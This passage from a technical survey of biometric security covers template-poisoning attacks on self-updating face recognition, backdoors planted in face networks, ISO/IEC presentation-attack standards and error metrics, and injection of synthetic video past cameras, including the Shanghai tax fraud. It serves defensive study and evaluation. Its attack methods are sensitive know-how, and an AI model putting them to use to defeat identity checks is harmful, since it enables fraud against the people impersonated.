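Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on an eigenface system with 40 users. They had photographed each user 60 times with a webcam, in two sessions about two weeks apart. They set the acceptance threshold for a FAR of 1% and the update threshold for a FAR of 0%, then simulated an attack by every user on every other user, which gave 1,560 pairs. The fakes were computed images that an attacker could print and hold up to the camera.

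With a finite window and *n* = 10, an attacker's chance of getting in with their own face rose from about 1% to between 10% and 20% after five fakes, and to nearly 50% for most victims after ten. The victims' genuine accept rate (GAR) hardly changed in the first five steps, so they would have had little reason to complain, but it had fallen considerably for most of them after ten. Most attacks replaced the template completely after 10 to 20 fakes, which by the formula means the attackers' faces were typically one to two times d_c away from the victims' templates. With *n* = 5, the attackers achieved almost the same results in half the steps. An infinite window made the attack much slower, although the FAR still rose noticeably after a few fakes.

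The strict update threshold did not prevent any of this, because the researchers had calculated the fakes to meet it. Yet it blocked most legitimate updates, so most users' templates never changed when the researchers ran the system without an attack.

The system performed poorly even before the attack, with a GAR below 50% for several users. The simulation also assumed that only the attacker's samples updated the template during the attack. On a real device, the owner's samples would update it too, repeatedly shifting it back toward the owner. The attacker also had full knowledge of the system, including the victim's template and both thresholds.

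*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) relaxed some of these assumptions and found that the attack also succeeded against several templates per user, against different matchers and when the attacker had more realistic knowledge. Roli and colleagues give an example, with *n* = 5, in which the attacker does not know the template and starts from a similar photograph, for instance from a social network. The attack took more fakes than it did with perfect knowledge, but in both cases the attacker had a high chance of getting in after about half of the fakes. The victim's GAR also fell quickly, which they describe as a side effect that a system can reduce by storing several templates for each user.

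### Template sanitization

The defense in the 2015 review monitors the template's movement instead of checking individual samples. After each update, the system compares the template with the version from *k* updates earlier. If the template has moved more than a set distance d_s, the system restores the old version and can alert an administrator. Russu calls this template sanitization. It assumes that an owner's samples shift the template in various directions and partly cancel out, while an attacker's samples all shift it in the same direction.

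The full-speed attack moves the template by *k* × d_c/*n* in *k* updates, so the limit d_s has to be smaller than that to detect it. In the example on the line, the template moves 4 units in four updates, so a system that allows only 2 would restore the old template. Russu's experiment began with ordinary visits by the user and by impostors. The defense detected the attack after four fakes, and the attack failed. Without the defense, the same attack took over the account.

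An attacker who knows about the defense can slow down. On the line, fakes placed only 2.5 units ahead of the template move it by half a unit each, or 2 units in four updates, which the system allows. The attacker then needs ten fakes instead of five to bring their own face within the update limit. Russu acknowledges this weakness but considers the defense worthwhile because it forces the attacker to make many more attempts. A smaller d_s slows the attacker further, but it also blocks more of the changes that self-update is meant to follow.

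Russu's experiment did not measure how often restricting updates to a small sphere would exclude genuine images of the user. In *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), the Oxford researchers Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic criticised the restriction because a man who grows a beard changes in one consistent direction, as an attacker's fakes do. They found that images of the same person with facial hair gathered in a region of their own, sometimes apart from the rest of the template, so a small sphere would keep them out.

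### Poisoning deep face recognition

By the late 2010s, eigenfaces were obsolete, and it was unclear whether the attack would work on neural networks. In *Fishy Faces* (2018), Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues attacked a system that used the neural network FaceNet to extract features and a separate trained classifier to make the decision. They made the system less reliable by adding one specially calculated image to the classifier's training data.

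Lovisotto and colleagues considered such attacks unrealistic. An attacker who can present any image to the system and get it past liveness detection can use a picture of the victim each time and has no need to poison anything. This objection is strong for a phone that the attacker has in hand. It is weaker for a guarded entrance, where an attacker might manage a few unobserved attempts with a fake but would later have to walk past the guard without it. Lovisotto and colleagues also objected that the earlier attacks locked the victim out, because a user who cannot get in will enroll again, which removes the poisoned template.

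The attacker therefore has to work under stricter conditions. The attacker can stand in front of the camera but cannot send it digital data, has one photograph of the victim, and does not know the stored template. Too many rejections could also end the attack. Apple's Face ID, for example, asked for a passcode after five failures. The attacker wears glasses with a colored pattern on the frame. A program calculates the pattern so that the network places the wearer's face partway between the attacker's and the victim's. The attacker needs a new pair for each step and eventually gets in without glasses.

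The attack targeted a system that adds every accepted face to the template. Face ID similarly added a new sample after a successful match of sufficient quality, while Microsoft's Windows Hello required a PIN or password before an update. The researchers tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs on three neural networks and counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary photographs. The table shows the success rates for FaceNet when the attacker knew the network and the system weighted all stored samples equally.

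| How the system judges a new face | After one accepted fake | After three | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average of the stored samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Distance from the closest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| A boundary learned from the stored samples | 6% | 35% | 81% |

Comparing a face with the closest stored sample is especially risky. In the example on the line, the system would store the first fake, at position 5, as a sample of its own instead of using it to move an average a fifth of the way. The attacker's face at 10 would then be only 5 units from a stored sample, and the system would accept it immediately.

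The victims' false reject rate barely changed, so the attack would have been hard to notice. *Biometric Backdoors* attributes the difference from the Cagliari results mainly to the system starting with ten samples instead of five and never discarding old ones. Such an infinite window slowed the attacker in the 2012 analysis, and here it also helped to hide the attack because the owner's original samples stayed in the template.

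The attack's success depended heavily on knowing the target network. When the researchers designed the glasses on one network and used them against another, the success rate after ten fakes ranged from 5% to 30% and averaged about 14%. Rates were only 9% to 27% even between two versions of FaceNet that differed only in their training photographs. Most failures occurred because the system never accepted the fakes. These figures may overstate the attack's success, because the attacker chose which glasses to try using a rule fitted to the target system.

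All of these results come from photographs to which the researchers added the glasses digitally. Earlier work had shown that printed glasses could deceive face recognition, but poisoning requires finer control because each fake must be the right distance from the template. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest calculating the pattern over many poses and lighting conditions.

They also proposed a detector that compares the directions of successive updates. It computes the vector between the user's average sample and each new sample, then the cosine of the angle between consecutive vectors. A cosine near 1 means that two updates shift the average in nearly the same direction. They compared poisoned updates with more than 1.1 million legitimate ones, including sequences in which the user had aged, grown a beard, turned the head or put on glasses. The sanitization experiment had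 not measured the defense's effect on legitimate updates in this way.

The detector's equal error rate was between 5% and 8% overall, depending on the network, and between 11% and 15% for users who wore glasses, particularly sunglasses. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second fake, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photographs. The system would also discard several percent of genuine updates, but this is tolerable because the user still gets in.

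The detector compares neighboring updates, so it could miss an attack that succeeds with only one. Where the system uses the closest stored sample, a single fake was enough in 40% of the FaceNet attacks. The tests also used uninterrupted series of fakes. A phone's owner may unlock it dozens of times between the attacker's attempts, so the fakes would rarely be consecutive and the detector could miss them.

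### Poisoned templates and poisoned networks

Later researchers have extended template poisoning to other traits. *Comprehensive Survey* (2023) classes "template update attack" separately from the theft or alteration of templates and from presentation attacks. It cites an attack on self-updating fingerprint systems that reduced their authentication performance by 42.86%. It defines the attack as replacing stored templates with the attacker's own data, which would also cover someone who breaks into the database at point 6. In the Cagliari and Oxford attacks, however, the system itself makes the change, so restricting who may write to the database does not stop them.

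An attacker can also target the network that extracts features in a deep face recognition system. Lovisotto and colleagues distinguish poisoning this network from poisoning one user's template. Many companies use networks that someone else has trained, and *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes how an attacker in that supply chain could plant a backdoor. In one such attack, the training data includes photographs of the attacker in subtle makeup, labeled with another person's name. The network learns to associate the makeup with that person, so the attacker can later wear it to be accepted. The backdoor reaches every customer who installs the network, whereas a poisoned template opens a single account. Existing remedies, such as retraining the network or removing some of its neurons, require a lot of computation for large systems and begin only after the network has learned the backdoor.

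## Standards for presentation attacks, 2011 to 2026

The Cagliari and Oxford poisoning attacks both began with something false in front of a camera, at point 1 on the IBM list. During the same years, standards committees and testing laboratories developed vocabulary, error rates and certificates specific to point 1. They did so because buyers still had no agreed way to check a manufacturer's claim that its sensor resisted fakes, a problem left over from the gelatin-finger tests.

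### From spoofing to presentation attacks

Biometrics researchers used to call a fake trait a spoof and the defense against it liveness detection. The European Union's research project TABULA RASA (Trusted Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks) still used the older word. Roli and colleagues reported in 2013 that the project had deceived systems that recognize people by their speech or gait, as well as those that use fingers or faces. The idea of a fake trait was too narrow, because someone can imitate another person's walk without making an artificial object.

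The biometrics committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, introduced the more general term "presentation attack". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2016) defines it as a presentation to the system's capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The presentation attack instrument is whatever the attacker presents. It may be an artificial object, such as a gelatin finger or a printed photograph, but it may also be a dead person's finger or the attacker's own altered fingerprint.

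Altered fingerprints help explain why the committee chose a broader term than "liveness". *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2020), a talk by the head of one of the committee's working groups, includes a 1997 example of a finger whose ridges had been altered in a Z shape. The finger was alive, so a perfect liveness detector would have passed it. The standard treats liveness detection as one kind of presentation attack detection, useful against a rubber finger but not against surgery or make-up.

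The opposite of an attack is a bona fide presentation, which someone makes without the goal of interfering with the biometric system. The 2016 edition called this a "normal presentation", and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) replaced the term to match the rest of the series. The definitions of an attack and a bona fide presentation both depend on the person's intent, which no sensor can measure. ISO/IEC acknowledges this in a note. If a detector flagged a user wearing heavy make-up for a party, a tester would count that as an error because the user meant no harm.

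The standard divides attackers by what they want. An impostor wants the system to recognize them as someone else, either a particular person or any enrolled person. A concealer wants the system not to recognize them at all. A concealer can be a legitimate user. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) mentions a phone owner who is forced to unlock the device and would prefer it to stay locked. NIST uses "impersonation" for the impostor's goal and "evasion" for the concealer's, although in machine learning "evasion" covers both.

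### One arrow in the diagram

The ISO/IEC 30107 standard has four parts. Part 1 (second edition, August 2023) contains the definitions and general framework. Part 2 (2017) specifies data formats that let a sensor report the kind of detection it used and the result to another system. Part 3 (second edition, January 2023) explains how to test detectors and report the results. Part 4 (first published in 2020) adapts the tests to mobile devices that recognize their users locally.

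Part 1 has a diagram of attack points, which the caption in the 2016 edition describes as "inspired by" an earlier work. *The ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard for testing of Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch and Thieme, 2016) identifies that work as the IBM researchers' article in the *IBM Systems Journal*. Busch's 2020 talk uses the diagram's numbers for three targets (1 for the capture device, 2 for data transmission and 6 for data storage), and all three match the IBM list of 2001. The IBM list therefore has a documented influence on an international biometric standard. The 2023 edition keeps the diagram but drops the credit.

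The standard covers only the arrow marked 1, and only when the sensor is working properly. It does not cover an attacker who replaces the sensor or taps its cable. According to ISO/IEC, other documents had already covered attacks elsewhere in the system. The risk at the sensor was limiting the use of biometrics where nobody supervises the user, such as remote log-in over untrusted networks, and guidelines on electronic authentication did not recommend biometrics for that reason. Ratha and colleagues were concerned about the same setting in 2001.

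Falade, Charrier and Rosenberger (2021) give another reason to treat point 1 separately. In *Les attaques par présentation des systèmes biométriques*, they reproduce the eight IBM points and consider the attack at point 1 the only one specific to biometrics. Bolle and colleagues had instead grouped fakes at the sensor with recordings replayed behind it. The ISO/IEC definition of a presentation attack includes a video of the victim shown to the camera on a tablet, but not the same video fed in electronically. A European specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers attacks of the electronic kind.

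The standard also leaves out morphing, in which an applicant enrolls with a photograph that blends two faces so that both people can later use the same passport. An honest official may accept the photograph because it looks genuine, and the attack then affects the stored template. ISO/IEC notes that the methods for testing morph detectors are similar to those for testing presentation attack detectors.

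### Counting the fakes that get through

A detector can make two kinds of error. It can miss an attack, or it can flag an honest user. Part 3 measures the misses with the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the false alarms with the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). For each presentation *i*, let Resᵢ be 1 if the detector classifies it as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as bona fide. Then

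APCER = 1 − (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Resₙ) / n, for n attacks with one kind of fake

BPCER = (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Resₘ) / m, for m bona fide presentations

The standard calls one kind of fake a species of instrument, meaning fakes that share a production method but copy different people. Gelatin fingers made the same way from 20 volunteers belong to one species, and silicone fingers to another.

Suppose a laboratory tries three kinds of fake on a face recognition system, with 100 attempts each.

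| Kind of fake | Attempts | Attacks missed | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Photograph on a tablet | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Silicone mask | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The detector missed 27 of 300 attacks, or 9%. But an attacker who knows about the masks will use one, and will get past the detector one time in five. The average also depends on which fakes the laboratory tested. If it added seven kinds of fake that the detector always caught, with 100 attempts each, the average would fall to 2.7%, although the masks would work as well as before. Busch and Thieme therefore report the highest APCER, which here is 20%.

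ISO/IEC illustrates the same problem with two systems and ten kinds of fake. The first system detects every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of each kind. The first is less secure despite its better average, because anyone who discovers the tenth kind can get past it every time. If the operator could keep attackers from using that kind, for instance with a guard who would notice it, the first system would be more secure.

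Comparing a sheet of paper with a custom silicone mask that cost more than $3,000, like the one in Busch's talk, may also seem unfair. Part 3 therefore takes the worst result within a given attack potential, a rating of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. In the example, the laboratory could report 5% for attackers who can use only photographs and 20% for those who can afford a mask.

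These rates are estimates. If the attempts are independent, 20 misses in 100 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 13% to 29%, and a detector that misses none in 100 could still have a true miss rate of 3%. Repeated attempts with the same mask on the same wearer add less information than the same number of independent attempts. ISO/IEC points out that the uncertainty for each species also depends on how many fakes and people the laboratory used.

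A detector that flags everyone has an APCER of zero, so the APCER means little without the BPCER. Like a matcher, a detector has a threshold, and moving it lowers one error rate while raising the other. Busch describes one way to report both, which is to fix the APCER at 5% and give the BPCER at that setting. The right balance depends on how common attacks are. If one in 10,000 travellers at an automated border gate uses a fake, a BPCER of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for every attacker.

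An impostor's fake must get past the detector and also match the victim's template. For a complete verification system, part 3 uses the impostor attack presentation accept rate, the share of attacks with one kind of fake that end in acceptance. If 20 of 100 masks get past the detector and the matcher then accepts 15 of them, this rate is 15%. Matsumoto's results with gelatin fingers were of this kind. The 2016 draft of the standard called a similar measure a "match rate". The newer name is more accurate because the outcome depends on the detector as well as the matcher.

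An operator can lower the accept rate for attacks by making the matcher stricter, but the matcher then rejects more honest users. The 2023 edition added a measure that reveals this, the sum of the accept rate for attacks and the false reject rate. If a stricter threshold cuts successful attacks from 15% to 10% but raises false rejections from 4% to 12%, the sum rises from 19% to 22%.

### NIST's test of 82 face algorithms

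Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, applied these measures to 82 algorithms from 45 developers. They used about 20,000 attack presentations of nine kinds and 21,000 bona fide ones, mostly still photographs. The algorithms worked only from existing color images, so they could not flash a light, use a depth sensor or prompt the person to blink, as a phone might.

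All the algorithms were designed to detect impersonation, and 27 were also designed to detect evasion. The table gives the lowest APCER any algorithm achieved on still images with its threshold set to give a BPCER of 1%. The best algorithm varied from row to row, so no single algorithm achieved all these results.

| Kind of attack | Lowest APCER, impersonation | Lowest APCER, evasion |
|---|---|---|
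| Photograph on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with its edges outside the picture | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | Not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | Not tested | 5.2% |

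Because APCER is taken from the type of attack an algorithm detects worst, and no algorithm missed fewer than 13% of type 4 attacks, every algorithm had an APCER of at least 13% for impersonation at this setting. With the threshold tightened to catch 99% of these attacks, the best algorithm flagged 20% of honest users. The algorithms detected printed photographs so much better that a buyer who saw only those results would have thought the problem was solved.

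In the ordinary images of photograph attacks, the edge of the paper or tablet was usually visible, along with the hands holding it. When Ngan and colleagues zoomed in until these were out of view, error rates increased for all the algorithms, in some cases considerably. The algorithms had probably relied partly on the edges and hands, which an attacker can keep out of the picture.

Algorithms generally detected impersonation better than evasion, even on the same kinds of attack. Ngan and colleagues suggest that developers had built the two detection functions to target different attacks. They also found that adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack. Many algorithms improved when given video instead of a still image, but the test had only ten videos of silicone masks, too few to measure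 a low error rate. NIST later scheduled the test to restart in the second half of 2025 with new datasets.

### Who sets the pass mark

Part 3 specifies how laboratories measure and report errors but does not set a maximum acceptable APCER. A claim that a product "meets ISO 30107-3" therefore means little unless it includes the results and the fakes used. Organizations that buy, certify or regulate biometric products set the pass marks.

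The FIDO Alliance certifies biometric products based on tests by accredited laboratories. Because it assesses the complete product, it limits the share of attacks that end in acceptance. It applies this limit separately to each kind of fake. The 2017 edition of NIST's digital identity guidelines, written for US government agencies, similarly recommended that a system stop at least 90% of attacks of each type. The system in the three-fake example would meet this threshold for photographs. It would fall short for masks if the matcher accepted all 20 that the detector missed, even though the average for all three fakes, 91%, is above the threshold. The current edition, SP 800-63-4, also relies on part 3 for testing.

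The US Department of Homeland Security has tested detectors in an operational scenario that included live capture, whereas NIST used archived images. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* describes a 3% limit on the BPCER. The department published the results without naming the vendors, and ID R&D then identified itself as the maker of a product that had caught every attack and met the limit on both Android phones in the test. Anonymity encourages companies to take part, but buyers hear mainly about the successes because companies with poor results have no reason to identify themselves.

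Products can also go through a more formal security evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for examining IT products. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* extends that scheme to recognition errors and presentation attacks. An evaluator can then consider whether an attacker could bypass the detector, which part 3 leaves out.

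### Fakes that nobody has tested

A detector that stops every known fake may still fail against a new one. This matters more because many detectors learn from examples. Falade and colleagues describe the LivDet competitions, held since 2009, in which researchers submit detectors for testing on shared collections of real and artificial fingerprints. Detectors based on hand-designed measures of image texture reached about 90% accuracy, while neural networks, which appeared in the competition in 2015, reached up to 99%. However, a network that recognizes gelatin and silicone may not have learned what distinguishes skin from every other material.

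ISO/IEC largely accepts the objection. In ordinary biometric testing, a second representative group of people should produce roughly the same error rates as the first. No representative sample of fakes exists, because any material that can hold a ridge pattern could be used to make a fake finger, and its age, thickness, moisture and temperature all affect the result. A tester could easily define tens of thousands of species of fake. A proper statistical test would take hundreds of thousands of presentations and would still not predict how the detector would respond to a new material.

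Successful attacks are therefore more informative than failed ones, because one accepted fake proves that the attack can work, while 100 rejected fakes may mean only that the tester lacked skill. Another laboratory may get a different rate with the same materials. Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium* reports a vendor's announcement of a 0% APCER against printed and digital images, videos and "Hollywood-quality masks". This is good evidence about those fakes as used by those testers, but it does not establish that the product's error rate is zero for masks in general.

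The standard keeps the results for each species of fake separate, so that nobody can treat an average as a prediction about new fakes. It advises testers to assume that the attacker makes fakes of the best quality, and it includes a procedure for repeated testing to find the most effective ones. This gives a minimum detection rate for the fakes in the test. The evaluator then rates how much effort and expertise the successful fakes required. A certificate can thus establish that well-known attacks requiring little effort or expertise no longer work, though it cannot rule out more demanding or unknown ones.

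To keep developers from tuning their algorithms to the test, NIST did not tell them which attacks it used. Ngan and colleagues chose only attacks that were already public. After the evaluation, NIST disclosed the types that several developers could detect well and withheld the rest. The secrecy makes the test a better measure of how well an algorithm detects attacks its developer did not specifically prepare for. The test still cannot measure performance against attacks that nobody has yet invented, and buyers cannot judge whether an undisclosed type, such as type 4, is a realistic threat to them.

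Certificates also become outdated. ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to a detector's hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, and a phone may receive many software updates after certification. Testing laboratories quoted in the trade press also stress the need for up-to-date tests.

Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that laboratory results can make systems look weaker than they are in practice. Most of the weaknesses academics have reported are still at the laboratory stage. Europol recommends that police forces record and label real incidents, which would reveal the fakes criminals use. It also expects standards to make detectors easier to compare, but ISO/IEC is more cautious because error rates from different laboratories may not be comparable even when the tests are similar. Comparisons are safer within a single evaluation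 such as NIST's, where every algorithm was tested on the same images.

### What machine learning security could borrow

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning would benefit from an agreed vocabulary. Even "evasion" currently means something different to them than it does to biometrics researchers. The ISO/IEC terms separate the attacker's goal (impersonation or concealment) from what the attacker presents and where. A malware detector or a chatbot would need different categories, but researchers could define them in the same way before comparing results.

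Error rates for each type of attack would be easy to adopt. A model that resists 95% of all attempts may fail against one method every time, like the system in the ISO/IEC example. A table with one row per method would show this, provided it also gave the share of legitimate inputs that the defense blocked. Both measures are already used beyond the sensor. NIST's *FATE MORPH* reports how many morphed photographs a detector misses when it wrongly flags 0.3% of genuine ones.

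Accredited laboratories could test machine learning models on attacks that the developers have not seen. This should be easier than testing fingerprint sensors, because a laboratory can store thousands of digital inputs and run them again after every update. Physical fakes dry out, and many biometric detectors use extra sensors whose signals a tester cannot simply record and replay, so ISO/IEC considers automated testing of these detectors often impossible.

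A stored collection, however, contains only existing attacks. Ngan and colleagues tested every algorithm on the same archived images without adapting them to any one algorithm's weaknesses, whereas the Cagliari framework tailors the attack to the system. A laboratory that tested a self-updating system with a fixed set of photographs would probably have missed the poisoning attack.

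## Images and video injected past the camera, 2018 to 2026

A presentation attack detector examines whatever is in front of the sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false data into the channel between the sensor and the feature extractor (point 2 on the IBM list), so there may be nothing in front of the sensor to examine.

Injection became a pressing concern once banks and government offices began to check identities through people's own phones and computers, because apps and web browsers created new opportunities to change the data on its way to the recognition system. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection*, a 2024 proposal for an international standard, gives this as the reason for writing the standard.

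### A camera that belongs to the applicant

Bolle and colleagues warned in 2002 that a remote attacker might be able to open the biometric device. At an office door, an attacker would have to open the employer's camera, perhaps in view of a guard. But someone who applies for a bank account through an app owns the phone, including the camera, the operating system and the connection between them. The bank receives only the data sent over the internet.

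An organization can control the sensor even when the applicant is somewhere else. NIST's *Supervised Remote Identity Proofing* describes an option, included in the previous edition of the agency's identity guidelines, in which applicants use equipment that the identity provider controls. NIST intended this to be about as secure as meeting in person, but applicants who have to travel to special equipment lose much of the convenience of applying from home.

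On an ordinary computer, injection takes little skill because an attacker can use a virtual camera, a program that other software recognizes as a camera but delivers whatever video its user chooses. People also use these programs legitimately in video calls. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) describes attacks on phones as more sophisticated and says they may involve the hardware, the software or the network. Encrypting the connection to the bank does not help against a virtual camera, because the false video enters before the encryption begins.

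A virtual camera does not fit the IBM diagram perfectly, because it can either replace the sensor or change a real camera's picture on the way to the app. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, cite the 2001 IBM article and say that injection can target either the capture of the sample or its transmission.

Presentation attack detection cannot establish that data came from the applicant's camera. Suppose an attacker injects a recording of a victim's earlier, genuine session. The recording differs from a legitimate submission only in its source and date. Every frame shows a live person in front of a real camera, so even a perfect detector would find no mask, paper or screen.

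If the video is synthetic, a detector may notice flaws in it. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* therefore state that presentation attack detection offers some protection, since the attacker must both inject a forgery and make it good enough to pass, but that it is not sufficient in all cases. Biometric Update reported that Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs told the European Association for Biometrics that the best detectors easily recognize a video shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

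### The Shanghai tax invoices

Two people surnamed Wu and Zhou started defrauding a Chinese government tax platform in 2018. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou District announced the case in January 2021, and newspapers reported the details that March. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos of people nodding, shaking their heads, blinking and opening their mouths.

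A modified phone then sent the finished video to the platform in place of the camera feed. One suspect said that the camera never started and that the system "accepted that I was in front of the camera." After passing the identity check, the group could use its shell company to issue fake tax invoices to clients. Chinese authorities use tax invoices to track payments and detect tax evasion (The Star, 2021).

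The prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, later included the case in ATLAS, its public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) describes "losses of over $77 million," and AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in another database, reports that the two individuals collected that sum. But the face value of an invoice is not the amount that its seller earns or that the state loses in tax. The newspaper accounts mention earnings only of "millions of yuan," which could be a small fraction of the invoices' face value.

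Defeating face checks may also have been a business of its own. The journalist 袁 (2021) reported on a briefing by the Hongkou prosecutors about what appears to be the same case. The people who defeated the check had helped others pass checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. They faced criminal liability for infringing citizens' personal information.

AVID classifies the incident as an "adversarial example" at the deployment stage. An adversarial example is usually an input calculated to exploit a model's mistakes. Here, the matcher may have made no mistake, since the video showed the face of the person whose identity the group was using. The liveness check wrongly accepted an animated photograph, but the group could submit one only because the platform trusted the phone to send what its camera recorded. "Point 2" identifies that weakness more precisely than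 "deployment" does.

### How common injection is

Confirmed cases are few and vary greatly in size. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years. The description fits either an injected video or one shown to the camera on a screen.

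Another ATLAS case, published in December 2025, was a test rather than a crime. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that staff at the biometrics company iProov used widely available face-swapping tools and a virtual camera to pass a remote identity check under a false identity in a test environment. The test shows that the attack is possible, but iProov sells protection against such attacks and chose what to test.

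The large figures for injection attacks come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, a July 2026 article in Biometric Update, repeats a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. The forecast comes from a market report and buyers' guide that Biometric Update produced with the consultancy Goode Intelligence. A count of attacks is also a poor measure of harm unless it separates successes from failures, since one attacker with a script can make thousands of attempts. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider injection more dangerous than presentation attacks because it is so easy to repeat, while presentation attacks usually take manual work each time.

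### Synthetic video against commercial liveness checks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, measured how well commercial services resisted synthetic faces. They tested six leading Chinese providers whose liveness checks other companies build into their apps. The attacker in their threat model has one photograph of the victim and no inside knowledge of the service. The researchers tried six methods of generating fake images or video, and counted an attack as successful only if the fake passed the liveness check, any deepfake detector and the face matcher. The table gives results for the most successful methods.

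| What the user has to submit | Services tested | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph | 5 | Over 95% on two services |
| A short video | 5 | Over 40% on every service, over 90% on one |
| A video of the user speaking given digits | 4 | Over 60% on one service |
| A video of the user making given movements | 2 | About 80% on one service |

For comparison, Li and colleagues replayed ordinary images and videos of the victims as presentation attacks on two of the services, with success rates between 0% and 4.9%. The services resisted this older attack but were still vulnerable to the newer one. A German provider outside the main test had passed a presentation attack test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, yet it accepted 84% of the synthetic videos, and 82% when it also asked for movements.

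Asking for more movements did not help. One service accepted about 80% of the fakes whether it requested one movement or four. It checked that the movements took place but apparently not whether the face still looked natural during them. Four services asked users to speak digits, but only one properly compared the lip movements with the sound. That service rejected every fake whose lip movements did not match the sound, but accepted about 60% of the matching fakes made by the best method.

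One provider's deepfake detector accepted deepfakes made by one method more often than it accepted genuine videos. It passed about 60% of those deepfakes but only 37% of the genuine videos, which came from a public research collection.

Most of these tests sent files directly to the providers' servers, so they did not include any checks an app might make on the phone. Li and colleagues therefore also replaced the camera stream in four real apps, with the permission of volunteers who held accounts. The attack succeeded on all four, which belonged to an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city government. It also worked on three of four demonstration apps from providers. The fourth demonstration app checked whether successive video frames fitted together smoothly. The providers acknowledged the findings. Their defenses and the attackers' tools have both changed since 2022, so the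 percentages do not describe current products.

### Checking the device

Some defenses try to establish where the data came from. In device attestation, a protected component of the phone signs a statement about the device and its software, and the bank's server verifies the signature. A modified phone like the one in the Shanghai fraud should fail this check. An attacker with an unmodified phone can still hold a mask in front of the camera, so the bank needs presentation attack detection as well.

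In signed capture, the camera, or a secure chip next to it, signs each image so that the server can detect any later change. As with the IBM researchers' challenge-and-response fingerprint sensor, the signature should also cover a fresh number from the server, because otherwise an attacker could resend an old image with its valid signature. But customers already own billions of cameras that cannot sign images. Experts quoted by Biometric Update consider signing in the camera's built-in software technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon.

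A website can look for signs of a virtual camera without cooperation from the hardware. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work for the identity verification company Verigram, have the browser ask the camera to change its resolution and frame rate. A physical camera usually takes time to adjust, while a virtual one may respond almost at once or report a change it has not made. In one pair of sessions, the physical camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one to apply several of the settings.

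They trained a model on such responses, using data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The table shows its errors at three settings.

| Virtual cameras missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Only the first setting is usable for most purposes, and even at that setting the check rejects about one honest user in seven. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call the false alarm rate low, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, but they recommend the check only as one layer among several. An attacker might also learn to falsify the responses. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues judged that this would take more effort than it was worth, although that could change if many banks adopted the method.

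### Examining the video

Other defenses look for evidence in the picture or sound. Every camera sensor has small differences in how its pixels respond to light, and these leave a faint fixed pattern in its images. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) tested this pattern on deepfakes made from photographs taken with known cameras. The deepfakes passed a simple liveness check based on blinking and eye movements but failed the camera test. The method should also expose a video from someone else's phone, but it would not expose an old recording from the user's own phone, because that recording carries the expected pattern.

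Challenge and response detects old recordings, but a live face swap is harder to detect because the attacker makes the requested movements and the software puts the victim's face on them. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) instead uses challenges to make the software produce visible errors. The system asks the user to turn their head, change expression or cover part of their face, and looks for these errors while the user responds.

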